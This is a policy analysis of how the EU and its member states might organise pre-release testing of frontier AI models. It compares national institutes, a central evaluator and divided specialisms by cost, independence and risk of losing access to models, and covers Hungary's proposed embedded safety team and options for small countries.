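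Consultancies commonly help customers choose and install AI products. If Capgemini or Wavestone earned money from a developer's sales, it would have an interest in that developer's results. If it advised a developer on complying with the AI Act, it would be helping a client pass tests that it had designed. The Commission should publish both firms' income from AI developers and forbid them to give developers compliance advice while the contract runs. The consortium shouldn't be the only judge of its own tools. An outside body, such as Germany's BSI, could try them on an older model and report what they missed.

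### The Commission's plans for ENISA and a new evaluator

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to proposing a central institute. It says most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It promises an EU "evaluation capacity" in 2027 that draws on member states' expertise. The new body would test models' capabilities and safeguards, and give early warning of risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

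A shared European body would serve both the AI Office and the developers, who need outside evaluators under the Code of Practice. Working for developers could expose it to the same pressure from them that private evaluators face. The Commission could reduce that pressure by funding the body and choosing which models it tests.

ENISA's work has a different purpose. Its planned testing platform, due at the end of 2026, will let public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure test how well AI helps them defend a network. According to the plan, it isn't meant to check whether models comply with the AI Act. Participants must bring their own model access and tools and pay their own costs. A Slovenian hospital could use the platform to see whether a model finds flaws in a copy of the hospital's network, but the platform won't give Slovenia access to a model that its developer has withheld.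 ENISA itself has access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but that doesn't amount to an evaluation service for member states.

The plan also provides for a guide to how developers should grant access to models with advanced cyber abilities. It should cover what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government cuts off that access. The guide won't impose new duties on developers, so it can't prevent a loss of access, though it can help Europe prepare for one.

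### Hungary's safety team inside the developers

In October 2026 Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would join developers during development and testing, assess risks, and slow or stop work on a model if necessary, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that developers would have to accept the evaluators. The evaluators would be vetted and security-cleared in advance, and a network of national contact points would respond if a developer lost control of a model (Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*).

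The proposal goes well beyond current EU law, which gives officials no power to inspect a model developer's premises and may not cover models used only for research. Most of the leading developers are in California, where EU officials have no authority. The EU could require developers to host the team as a condition of selling in Europe, but it would have to pass a law first, and the American government might forbid its companies to agree.

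Staffing would be difficult too. If FAST put six people inside each of five developers, it would need 30, or about three-quarters of the AI Office's safety unit.

According to Portfolio, Anthropic's Dario Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluation, modelled on bank supervision, and would let an authority block a model. He and Tanács agree that voluntary promises aren't enough. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, has also called for Europe to play a major part in creating a framework, though that isn't an endorsement of FAST. Finland and Estonia have asked for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. EU leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

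Hungary could start with the contact points, which need no new powers over developers. Its proposal would be more persuasive if it had chosen its own AI authority.

### A strategy built on access

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) addresses a different concern, Europe's access to the most capable AI. It recommends guaranteeing that access, either by developing European models or by obtaining reliable access to foreign ones. It covers both options but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. A group of experts wrote the strategy between May and September 2026 in a personal capacity, with no funding from companies, governments or EU institutions. Industry experts could comment but had no veto.

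How Europe should organise its testing depends partly on whether it relies on American models. If it does, it needs evaluators who understand those models, but it also has reason not to provoke the companies and the government that supply them. A team with the power to halt a model in development, as Hungary proposes, could make guaranteed access harder to negotiate, while a body that finds flaws the developer can fix, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, might make it easier.

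### Three designs compared

Suppose Europe wants to test one new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Designing and running new tests takes 48 person-months per danger, at $12,000 per person-month. Ten national institutes working separately would each do all of this work, while a central institute would do it once. Alternatively, four national bodies could each take one danger. Coordination would then add 20% to the work, and a second body would spend nine person-months per danger rerunning the main tests.

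| | Full national institutes | Central institute | Divided specialisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Existing bodies can start now, but each negotiates access alone | Slow to set up, then one agreement per developer | Existing bodies can start once they agree how to share secrets |
| Staff cost | $23 million | $2.3 million | $3.2 million |
| Independence | Ten verdicts, each exposed to one government's industrial policy | No single government in control, but only one verdict | One main verdict per danger, with a check by a second country |
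| Chance of losing all access for a given danger in a year | 10% | 19% | 11% |

The last row is based on two guesses, a 10% chance each year that Washington bars all foreigners from the model and a separate 10% chance that any one body loses access for reasons specific to it. The central institute keeps its access only if neither happens, a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With divided specialisms, the second body needs its own agreement with the developer to serve as a backup. Without that backup, the chance of losing coverage of a given danger would rise to 19%, and the chance of losing coverage of at least one of the four would rise to 41%.

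Another American ban like the one in June 2026 would cut off all ten institutes on the same day, however Europe organised the work. Developers might also treat European bodies as a group and cut them all off after a dispute with the Commission, which would make the ten institutes less resilient than they appear in the table. In either case, saved transcripts and open-weight models would help more than adding another institute.

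Speed depends more on preparation than on the design. AISI could publish in six days because it already had its tests and a relationship with Anthropic. A central institute that opens in 2027 may take a year or more to develop comparable tests and relationships.

Dividing specialisms among countries seems the best value. For about $900,000 more than a central institute, Europe would get a second check on the main results and lose the access it needs to review a given danger roughly half as often. ANSSI and the BSI are obvious partners for cyberattacks, with one designing the tests and the other rerunning them. The other dangers should go to countries that already have the right experts, even if this leaves some large states without a specialism. A central institute would be better if developers refused to deal with more than one European body, or if governments wouldn't let their specialists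 share transcripts.

### What a small member state could do

A small country can be useful without an institute. Four evaluators would cost about $576,000 a year in staff. If they spent half their time on reviews, they would have 24 person-months a year, enough to read eight safety assessments, reanalyse the results for two models and rerun one set of tests. They could test open-weight models without anyone's permission. They could also regrade transcripts for a larger partner, giving it a second opinion from people with no stake in the original grades.

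The team should pick something that its country does unusually well. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, could build a realistic copy of a digital government for others to test models against. The Commission says it would rather adapt existing test networks than build new ones, so other countries could end up using Estonia's copy. A country with fewer specialists could provide native speakers to grade answers in its language, or lend one good engineer to the new EU evaluator.

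If the government cannot spare even four people, it can still name its AI authority, appoint a contact who answers the phone at night, and pass foreign institutes' warnings on to hospitals and small companies.
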